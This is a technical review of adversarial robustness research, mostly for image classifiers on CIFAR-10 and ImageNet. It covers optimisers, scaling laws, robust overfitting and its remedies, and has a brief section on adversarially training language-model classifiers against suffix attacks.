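Muon is a recent optimiser that updates each weight matrix differently from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD follows the gradient, usually averaged over recent steps, and a few directions often dominate this average. Muon splits the average into separate directions and gives them all the same weight. If the average is PΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strengths of the directions, Muon steps along PVᵀ.

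Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the optimiser Muon with SGD and AdamW on CIFAR-10. Training loss fell faster and more smoothly with Muon on all five architectures. They trained one of these, PreActResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters), on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. By epochs 10 to 15, its accuracy against the combined attacks was about 40–44% with Muon and 25–35% with SGD. Later in training, both levelled off at about 40%. Anyone who stopped the SGD run at epoch 15 could easily have mistaken slow training for a limit of the network.

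In other cases the choice of optimiser affected the final result. Yan and colleagues trained ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.7 million parameters, against ℓ∞ attacks. Its best robust test accuracy was 31.0% with SGD, 30.4% with Muon and only 12.1% with AdamW. The architecture can therefore represent a more robust model than the one AdamW found. With WRN-34-10, Muon's best AutoAttack accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 44.1% for SGD. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-50 reached 20.2% under the combined attacks with SGD and 16.2% with Muon, although Yan and colleagues thought Muon needed more tuning at that scale.

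They did not report final robust training error, so their study is better evidence about how fast Muon fits than about how closely it can eventually fit. Dong and colleagues did not include Muon among the optimisers they tried on random labels.

### What remains of the capacity explanation

The random-label experiments show that some neural networks have the capacity for robust fitting at 8/255, but others may lack it. In experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-18 was among the networks that had not reached zero robust training error after 100 epochs. Regularisation, training time and width could each help to explain the difference.

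Dong and colleagues measured the effect of regularisation on WRN-28-10 with TRADES. The table gives accuracy on attacked training images.

| Regularisation | True labels (%) | Random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65 | 99.55 |
| Weight decay | 99.53 | 99.53 |
| Dropout | 99.40 | 92.23 |
| Random crops and flips | 97.03 | 86.10 |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20 | 81.57 |
| Crops, flips and weight decay | 97.28 | 69.62 |

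They concluded that regularisation does not significantly affect a network's ability to memorise attacked images. That conclusion is too strong for random labels, where robust training accuracy fell by as much as 30 points, even though clean training accuracy stayed above 99%. With the true labels, the largest drop was only 2.6 points. Regularisation alone is therefore unlikely to stop a wide network from fitting CIFAR-10. But it lowers robust training accuracy more when the task is harder, so it could matter more for a small network that already fits the data poorly.

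Training time probably matters too. Dong and colleagues found that DenseNet-121 also fitted random labels with TRADES, but needed more epochs than the wide network. DenseNet-121 has only about 7 million parameters, fewer than ResNet-18's 11 million. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of capacity, especially between such different designs, but the result still makes it unlikely that ResNet-18 is too small to fit the true labels at 8/255.

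The cause of failure is less clear at larger budgets. At 32/255, neither PGD training nor TRADES fully fitted even the true labels. At 64/255, PGD training failed to converge, and TRADES reached a training accuracy of only about 50%. Dong and colleagues attributed these failures to unstable gradients too. But at 64/255, two balls overlap if their centres are less than 0.502 apart, and the mean distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, so a complete fit is impossible however good the optimiser. At 32/255, only unusually close pairs overlap, so the failure must come mostly from optimisation or capacity, and these experiments do not show which.

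### Telling the causes apart in a single run

When a run has levelled off, the most informative check is to keep the network and the final objective the same and change only how training reaches that objective. One can raise γ or ε gradually, start from weights trained with TRADES, or prune a larger robust network to the required size and continue training. If any of these gives a much lower robust training loss, the original run had not reached the network's limit. Augmentation, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing can all keep the loss up, so it makes sense to switch them off first.

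If every attempt fails, a capacity limit becomes more likely, but another method might still succeed. The case for a capacity limit is stronger if the network levels off at about the same loss with several optimisers and schedules, while wider networks reach a lower loss with the same settings. PGD training on random labels showed the opposite pattern, as wider networks also failed and a different method succeeded.

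Training on fewer images for the same number of steps can also help distinguish the two causes. A network that lacks capacity should still be able to fit a small enough subset. If it cannot robustly fit even a few hundred images whose balls do not overlap, the problem is more likely to be optimisation.

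## Scaling laws: how low the loss goes with more data and compute

In the runs behind their scaling laws, Bartoldson and colleagues used each training image about once, so memorising an image could not lower the loss on later ones. The images came from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. The smallest dataset had 5 million images, as many as an ordinary CIFAR-10 run processes in 100 epochs, and the largest had 100 million, the equivalent of 2,000 epochs. A few images repeated, mainly because interrupted jobs restarted in a new random order, but this had no notable effect. They measured the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images, so their results concern how robust a network becomes on new images, whereas the random-label experiments tested how well a network can fit its training images.

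### The fitted law

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on seven collections of generated images. They rated each collection by its FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. An FID of 0 would mean no measurable difference, and their collections ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. For ideal images, with an FID of 0, the law they fitted is

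L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A/N^α is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and B/D^β is the part that more images would remove. E, the irreducible loss, is what remains when both are unlimited. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the β in TRADES.)

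For imperfect images, the fit multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Worse images therefore raise the lowest reachable loss and reduce the gain from adding more images. The table below applies the law to the best image collection, which has an FID of 1.65. The last row converts loss to accuracy using a line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their own models, accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss.

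| | 6 million parameters, 5 million images | 316 million parameters, 100 million images | No limit on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss due to network size | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Loss due to number of images | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Loss that remains | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Total loss | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Robust test accuracy | 56% | 71% | 84% |

For the largest network, limited size accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.73 loss. Eliminating that 0.06 would add less than five points of accuracy.

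Capacity did matter for small networks. Their loss on large, high-quality datasets was higher than the law predicted, which Bartoldson and colleagues attributed to underfitting. The researchers left these runs out of the fit, although including them only changed E from 0.48 to 0.49.

The previous record holder, by contrast, was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. According to the scaling law, a smaller network trained on more images would make better use of the same compute. A network with 79 million parameters, trained this way, reached 71.59%.

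Further gains require large increases in network size and data because both exponents are small. Halving the loss due to network size takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the loss due to the number of images takes about 20 times as many images. Doing both takes roughly 370 times the compute. Each update is also slower than in ordinary training, since TRADES with a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited ideal images, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of 2024.

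### How firm the 90% ceiling is

With ideal images and no limit on model size or data, the predicted loss, E, is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, in which extra images stop helping sooner when their quality is poor. With that formula, E is 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%.

They trained with label smoothing, which keeps the loss from falling below about 0.50, and did not specify whether the test loss includes label smoothing. We therefore can't attribute all of E to the attack. The accuracy ceiling is less affected, because the line that converts loss to accuracy uses the same loss.

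However, the ceiling lies well outside the range of the data. The line fits the trained models closely, but their robust accuracies were far below 90%. The line also can't hold for every loss, since it would give accuracies above 100% at losses below 0.34.

The training runs are compatible with a floor on the loss, but they don't establish one. Its existence is partly an assumption, because both formulas contain a constant E and fitting them only determines its value. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law in compute, which has no such constant. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, about 40,000 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. This is below the limits of 0.56 and 0.55 that the other two formulas give for the same images, however much compute is used.

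Even if the floor E is real, it applies to one family of networks and one training recipe, and a different architecture or training method might have a lower one. The fit predicted the loss well on two sets of images that were not used to make it, so it is more reliable for predicting the loss of moderately larger runs than for estimating the ultimate limit.

### When an attack changes what the image shows

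Bartoldson and colleagues looked in the attacked images for an independent explanation of the ceiling. An attack can stay within its budget and still change what a person sees. In one example, a picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse after AutoAttack. They called such images invalid because the original label no longer fits.

Invalid images can set a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the altered horse image is also within ε of a photograph of a dog. As with two overlapping training balls, any network must misclassify at least one of the two photographs under attack, and its average loss on them is at least ln 2. If a share q of all images belongs to such pairs, the robust error is at least q/2 and the robust loss is at least q ln 2, however large the network is. With q = 0.2, the error is at least 10% and the loss is at least about 0.14.

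This is consistent with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes. Among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, no dog is close enough to a horse for their perturbation balls to overlap, so a network can learn to call the dog-like picture a horse without contradicting any other training example. But the set of all possible photographs contains far more dogs, and some may be close enough to that picture for the balls to overlap. The robust loss on new images can therefore have a minimum above zero even when the robust loss on a fixed training set can get arbitrarily close to zero.

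The attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that ten steps of PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog, though they did not estimate how often this happens. In a single pass through fresh data, the "horse" label on such an image conflicts with what the network learns from real dogs. If training repeats the same image hundreds of times, the network can memorise it as an exception.

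Bartoldson and colleagues used their best network, a wide ResNet with 366 million parameters, to find out how common invalid images are. They trained it on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set. It classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so 2,629 attacked images fooled it.

Three people and GPT-4 then sorted these images into the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The raters could not clearly recognise anything in the rest.

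The people correctly classified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network did, and estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises this estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

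The study was small, and all three raters were members of the research team. They saw each attacked image before the original, which may have helped them with the original. Still, every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked versions, so the attacks clearly affected people as well as the network. The 90.46% figure does not measure how robust people are to attack, because AutoAttack targeted the network, not them.

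The match between human accuracy of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% is suggestive but may be partly luck. The more flexible formula gives a ceiling of 87%, and the 727 invalid images make up only 7.3% of the test set, which would allow an accuracy of up to 92.7%. People made their other errors on images that counted as valid. The number of invalid images probably also depends on the network, since earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

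### The best results by 2026

In 2026, the 73.71% network still ranked first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack. Another entry scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It is the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small deviations in the network's internal features. An attack designed to get around MeanSparse reduced this entry's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

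The same thing happened in two other cases. MeanSparse appeared to raise the accuracy of a second CIFAR-10 network from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse appeared to raise the accuracy of the best network listed on RobustBench from 42.66% to 44.78%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 42.25%.

These results are a reason for caution about the ImageNet record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench at 4/255 is 62.12%, for a vision transformer with MeanSparse. The model's accuracy on clean images is 78.80%, and its robust accuracy can't exceed this because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. Much of the robust error on ImageNet is therefore ordinary classification error. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

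Among the CIFAR-10 entries, a PreActResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters reached 58.50% after training with 100 million generated images. Two wide ResNets with 267 million parameters each, about 24 times as many, reached only 57.14% and 57.61% without extra images. The training recipes differ, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that small capacity isn't the main obstacle to robustness on new images.

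*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of about 3 points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of about 13. Most of these models had ordinary training, and the attacks, which included geometric masks and changes of artistic style, could alter the image by any amount. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examined models that search text. Their robustness closely followed a scaling law in model size and data after adversarial training, but fit it poorly without that training. Neither study tested whether accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, so the question of the ceiling remains open.

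### More compute on the same data

Bartoldson and colleagues increased compute mostly by adding images or parameters. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) separated the effects of data and compute, using networks whose robustness can be proved.

These networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so moving the input by an ℓ2 distance r moves the vector of class scores by at most r. The difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · r. If the correct score leads every other by more than √2 · ε, no attack within distance ε can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images with such a lead, and it doesn't depend on how strong an attack is used to test the network.

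Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for the smaller subsets to keep total compute the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 on test images. When they kept the data fixed and increased only the compute, accuracy improved much less and leveled off.

The networks could fit the training set, so underfitting did not cause the flattening. Trained without augmentation and with a loss function that penalized narrow margins, they fitted CIFAR-10 robustly in 3,000 epochs. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, twice the radius usually used in adversarial training, but its test accuracy was much lower. Certified accuracy is proved for every perturbation within the radius, so gradient masking cannot inflate it, as it may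 have in the TRADES experiments on random labels. Prach and Lampert concluded that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although they expected larger networks to help once there is far more data.

They also proposed an explanation for why robust classification needs so much data. They split CIFAR-10 images into components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Leaving out the 512 components with the most variance removes about 98% of the total, but an ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% test accuracy. A robust network can make little use of such faint signals, because a small attack can overwrite them.

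The strongest components are robust but less informative. An ordinary network using only the top 16, which hold about 72% of the variance, could fit the training images but reached only about 43% test accuracy. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 with the faint components and left out those in between, ordinary training gave 86% test accuracy and robust training only 35%. The faint components are enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust network has to learn more complicated patterns from the strong ones, which takes more examples.

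In an artificial version of this problem, they proved that the amount of data needed can be exponential in the number of dimensions, d. The construction resembles the grid that Li, Jin and colleagues used for their bound on network size. Each combination of d − 1 coordinates, all +1 or −1, has an arbitrary label. One more coordinate, which is tiny, reveals the label unless an attacker erases it. Knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the labels of others. If d is at least 7 more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples, any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. For 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough.

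### Adversarially trained language models

Attacks on language models usually add text instead of slightly changing existing input values. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, GCG, appends ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the input and uses gradients to find replacements for those tokens that raise the loss.

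The suffix does not have to resemble the original text, so the attacked inputs do not form a small ball around it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. The robustness ratio ρ therefore has no direct counterpart. Fitting the whole set can still be easy in principle, because a classifier that ignored the last ten tokens would be immune to the attack. However, added text can change the correct answer, just as an image attack can change the correct class. Howe and colleagues ruled this out by construction for two tasks and checked random samples by hand for the others.

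Larger models were not reliably more robust before adversarial training. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than small ones to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. When attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, although the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew.

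*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed earlier data to measure how much compute adversarial training needs. For spam detection, the compute needed to reduce the GCG attack's success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger needed about four times the compute, but only about 40% as many training examples. As a share of the compute used for the model's original training, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The comparison between sizes is imperfect because smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly.

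All 16 of these runs reached the target, so model size was not an obstacle to this level of robustness. The obstacle was the choice of training attack, because none of the models reached the target when they trained against random suffixes instead of GCG. In those runs, GCG's lowest success rate was between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. Both studies measured how often attacks succeed, and robust loss can be well above zero even when the success rate is 10%.

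## Training curves: what happens when adversarial training continues

Adversarial training that repeats the same images many times can lead to robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises while robust training loss is still falling.

### When robust test error starts to rise

Rice and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped sharply after the first cut, to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4%, averaged over the last five epochs, while the robust training loss kept falling. The same thing happened on the other three datasets, where they used a smaller ResNet or, for ImageNet, a ResNet-50.

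| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) | Clean test error at the lowest point (%) | Final clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On every dataset except ImageNet, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. The ImageNet result comes from further training of a published network and is the noisiest, with robust error still varying by about nine points at the end.

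Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES, where robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.0% to 50.6%, and with FGSM training, where it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. The overfitting was milder under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

A low learning rate seems to trigger the rise in robust test error. On SVHN, where training started at a tenth of the usual learning rate, robust test error began to rise before the rate was first reduced. One published ImageNet network, trained against ℓ2 attacks, changed little during further training until the learning rate dropped again.

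Robust overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting that Pan studied, which can be detected by using a stronger attack on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on its training images, and its resistance declines only on held-out images.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) report networks that were still far from fitting their training data exactly when robust test accuracy peaked. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. At their peaks, all ten networks misclassified the same 8,360 training images under attack, so each had a robust training error of at least 17%. The fit can be much closer by the end of training. In a related experiment, networks that learned from a very confident teacher finished with a robust training error of about 4%. The wide network of Dong and colleagues, trained without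 regularisation, got close to zero.

### Early stopping and its competitors

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Choosing that version on the test set would make the result look better than it is, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images instead. With a PreActResNet-18, the version chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the lowest error at any point in the run, 46.7%.

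Early stopping also explains some apparent progress in training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, which many people saw as a clear advance on standard PGD training. But the public TRADES code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues stopped standard PGD training at its best point, the same architecture reached a robust error of 42.3% against the same attack.

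They then looked for a learning-rate schedule that would avoid the problem. Smaller steps, a linear decline and a cosine curve all made the error curve smoother, but the error still turned upwards, and its minimum was worse than with the sudden cut. A cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls to zero, reached its lowest error near the end of training, but extending it from 200 to 300 epochs made both the lowest and the final error worse. For FGSM training, a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% error, close to the minimum of the longer run. A short schedule of the right length can therefore act as early stopping.

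They also tested common remedies for ordinary overfitting on the smaller network, tuning each one separately.

| Method | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
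| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

The paper gives two final figures for the ℓ2 penalty, both worse than early stopping. Stronger penalties removed the gap between training and test error, but the fit was much worse. Extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. In those runs, the difference between the best and final figures came mostly from fluctuations of up to ten points between epochs, with no steady decline.

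### Why width helps when more training hurts

In ordinary training, test error often follows a pattern called double descent as networks grow. It falls, rises around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Longer training also allows a closer fit, so one might expect it to lower test error eventually too.

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer ResNets of many widths and found that greater width and longer training have opposite effects on robust test error. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 reduced the lowest error reached during training from 43.2% to 41.8%, and the error at the end of training from 51.4% to 48.8%. At every width, however, the final network was less robust on test images than an earlier checkpoint that fit the training images less closely. Robust test error also followed a double-descent curve as width increased. The second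 descent began at a width factor of about 5, before the networks were wide enough to fit the training set robustly.

A likely reason is that width changes what a network can learn from an image, while longer training makes the same network fit images it has not learned from. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten seeds each, and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack when each network was at its peak. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,697 for the wide WRN-28-10. The wider network has therefore learned more of the training set by the time it peaks.

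This explains the higher peak better than it explains the later decline. Robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' wide network and by 7.7 points in the ResNet-18 of Dong and colleagues, even though WRN-28-10 has only a third as many of these hard images as ResNet-18.

### Labels that are too certain

Dong and colleagues blamed the fall in robustness late in training on one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the correct class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can make them ambiguous. The label is still correct, but the network should not be trained to be completely certain of it. Early in training, the network mostly fits the easier images. After the learning rate drops, it memorises the hard ones too, and its robustness on new images falls.

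Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting when the perturbation budget was small, as one would expect if attacked images near the boundary were the problem. They also ranked the training images by adversarial loss in two networks trained from different seeds. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that difficulty depends on the images and not on the particular training run, but it does not show that memorising hard images causes the decline.

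### Losing features that classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) proposed that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But wheels also raise the network's score for "truck" when the image shows a car, and a one-hot label penalises any probability on "truck". Once the robust loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only one class has.

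To test this, they measured how much each feature in the last layer contributed to each class score on attacked images. They then calculated the similarity between every pair of classes and added up the positive values, so a higher total means more shared features. For a PreActResNet-18, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at peak robust accuracy and 9.0 at the end of training. The total also fell late in training on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks and in a small vision transformer.

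They also analysed a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and noise of standard deviation σ. The model gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to its shared features. The loss depends on how far the correct class leads its strongest rival. On average, after the worst attack within ε, this lead is

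w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

When the model compares the correct class with a rival, the feature those two classes share cancels out, leaving the correct class's own feature and the one it shares with the third class. This second feature differs for each rival, and the loss depends on the stronger rival, which lowers the feature's average contribution by σ/√π. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training therefore sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds 0.36 but keeps w₁ positive up to ε = 0.5.

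Robust accuracy, by contrast, always improves as w₂ rises from zero to w₁, because using several noisy features averages out some of the noise. The training loss can therefore be lower for a less robust classifier. Label smoothing raises the value of ε at which the model stops using shared features.

This result describes the best solution at each budget, but it does not explain why a real network would learn shared features and then drop them 100 epochs later at the same budget. Measurements on real networks show that order of events, but the loss of shared features could be a side effect of memorisation rather than the cause of the decline.

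### Memorised noise and thinner margins

Lee and Chung's account does include timing. In their model, one patch of each image contains a robust signal and the other patches contain random noise. Most images have a signal that the network can learn, but a few have a signal that it cannot represent. The network first learns the signal it can represent, and the images that contain it then have a low loss and hardly affect the weights. The other images still have a high loss, and the only way to reduce it is to memorise their noise. An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and overwhelm the real signal.

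They proved that with no unlearnable images in the training set, robust test error tends to zero. With a small share of them, it ends up at one half or more, no better than guessing between two classes. Without constants and logarithms, their bounds imply that

time to memorise noise / time to learn the signal ≈ N(α / (σₙ√d))³

where N is the number of training images, α the strength of the signal, σₙ the size of the noise and d the number of values in a patch. In their simulation, N = 200, α = 5, σₙ = 0.4 and d = 100, which gives a ratio of about 390. This would explain why robust accuracy has time to peak before it falls. The theorem assumes the mismatch that it blames, however, since the model's weights can never respond to the unlearnable signal.

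The experiments on real images are more persuasive. Lee and Chung took the 5,217 images that every ResNet-18 had misclassified, shuffled their labels and trained a new network with PGD. Robust test accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the correct labels, including the late decline. When they instead shuffled the labels of the same number of easy images, test accuracy was much lower throughout training. ResNet-18 therefore seems to learn almost nothing useful from the correct labels of the hard images.

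Lee and Chung call the hard images "robustly unlearnable" and attribute them to the limited capacity of the architecture. Yet by the end of training in this experiment, ResNet-18 classified nearly 100% of them correctly under attack, even with shuffled labels. The network had enough capacity to fit these perturbation balls but could not learn features from them that worked on other images. PGD training had failed to fit fully random labels, and it probably succeeded here because only about 10% of the labels were wrong. This run lasted 200 epochs, so its success makes it more likely that ResNet-18's incomplete fits after 100 epochs were partly due to short training.

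Lee and Chung also examined the test images that lost robustness between the peak and the end of training. These made up 10.2% of the CIFAR-10 test set, while another 3.3% became robust over the same period. The final network still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as the attack grew stronger. The decision boundary had moved closer to these images without crossing most of them, which fits the stable clean error in Rice and colleagues' results.

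### Comparing the explanations

The three accounts overlap, since fitting an overconfident label on a hard image could be what makes a network memorise noise or drop shared features. Their predictions differ more clearly for large perturbation budgets. If certainty is the wrong target for ambiguous images, a larger budget should make more images ambiguous and the decline worse. The decline does get worse up to about 8/255, but it gets smaller beyond that. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy fell from its peak by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255.

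Wei and colleagues argue that a network trained with a very large budget never learns many shared features and so has fewer to lose. Their similarity score supports this, peaking at 25.6 with a budget of 8/255 but at only 17.5 with 16/255. But peak accuracy was also lower at the larger budgets, and accuracy fell by between 10% and 12% of its peak at all three budgets. Larger budgets also leave more of the training set unfitted, so there is less memorisation to do harm. These results therefore don't count strongly against the other two explanations.

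The results with shuffled labels support explanations based on hard images. So does another experiment by Lee and Chung, who built training sets from easy CIFAR-10 images and replaced up to 20% of them with hard ones. The more hard images they included, the larger the decline. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between two curves, although the similar declines in narrow and wide networks remain unexplained.

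### Softening the labels

Under all three accounts, less certain labels should help. Dong and colleagues tested several ways of softening labels on ResNet-18. Their own method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image, with 90% of the weight on the old average and 10% on the new prediction. A penalty discourages the network from moving away from this average, so an image that got low-confidence predictions early in training is less likely to get high-confidence ones later.

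| Method | Highest AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Final AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with one-hot labels | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Co-teaching | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 |

The "highest" column uses the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy on test images. Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, still left a decline of 4.6 points. Self-adaptive training, distillation and temporal ensembling adjust the target for each image, and they reduced the decline to about one point or less. In co-teaching, two networks choose training images for each other and leave out those that look mislabelled. This method also nearly stopped the decline, which suggests that much of the harm comes from a limited set of images.

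Distillation trains a "student" network to match the probabilities of a "teacher" network. Lee and Chung compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. On the hard images, one teacher's predictions were nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.06 nats, while the other's were very uncertain, at 1.88 nats out of a possible 2.30. Students of the low-entropy teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.7% under AutoAttack. Students of the high-entropy teacher lost 0.5 points and ended at 50.6%.

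The confident teacher was more robust than the unsure one, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.1% compared with 57.7%, but the unsure teacher's students did better. In these experiments, a teacher's own robustness was therefore a poor guide to how well its students would do. The better students also fitted their training images much less closely, with about 83% robust training accuracy compared with 96%.

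### Averaged weights and flatter minima

Another approach is to keep a running average of the network's weights during training and use the averaged network for testing. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that averaging raised robust accuracy but did not stop the later decline. The influence of older weights on the average gradually fades, so the average eventually consists of overfitted ones.

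Averaging worked better with CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. CutMix kept robust accuracy from declining but did not raise its peak. Networks from successive epochs were therefore about equally good, and their average kept improving until training ended. Together, CutMix and averaging reached a robust accuracy of 60.1%, about three points above the previous best result without extra data. This partly reverses the finding by Rice and colleagues, who tested augmentation without averaging, that it adds nothing to early stopping.

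One argument for averaging is that it leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the adversarial loss. Dong and colleagues compared four measures that might predict the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data, and found that flatness was the most reliable. Networks trained on random labels scored as simpler than networks trained on the true ones on some of the other measures. The correlation with flatness does not show that making a minimum flatter will prevent robust overfitting.

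The optimiser can also change the size of the decline. When Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 for 100 epochs, its robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.7% with SGD but only from 43.9% to 43.7% with Muon. Muon's final network was more robust than SGD's, but SGD with early stopping gave a more robust network than either.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes another approach, BETA, which changes the objective that the attack maximises. BETA treats training as a game in which the attack looks directly for a misclassification while the network still minimises an ordinary loss. Because BETA changes the attack but not the labels, the late part of its training curve is a useful test of the theory that overconfident labels are to blame.

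### Longer runs on generated images

Longer training stops being harmful when there are enough new images. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 images from outside CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared. Images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 were also very effective. With these generated images and CutMix, their best network reached 64.2% accuracy against AutoAttack.

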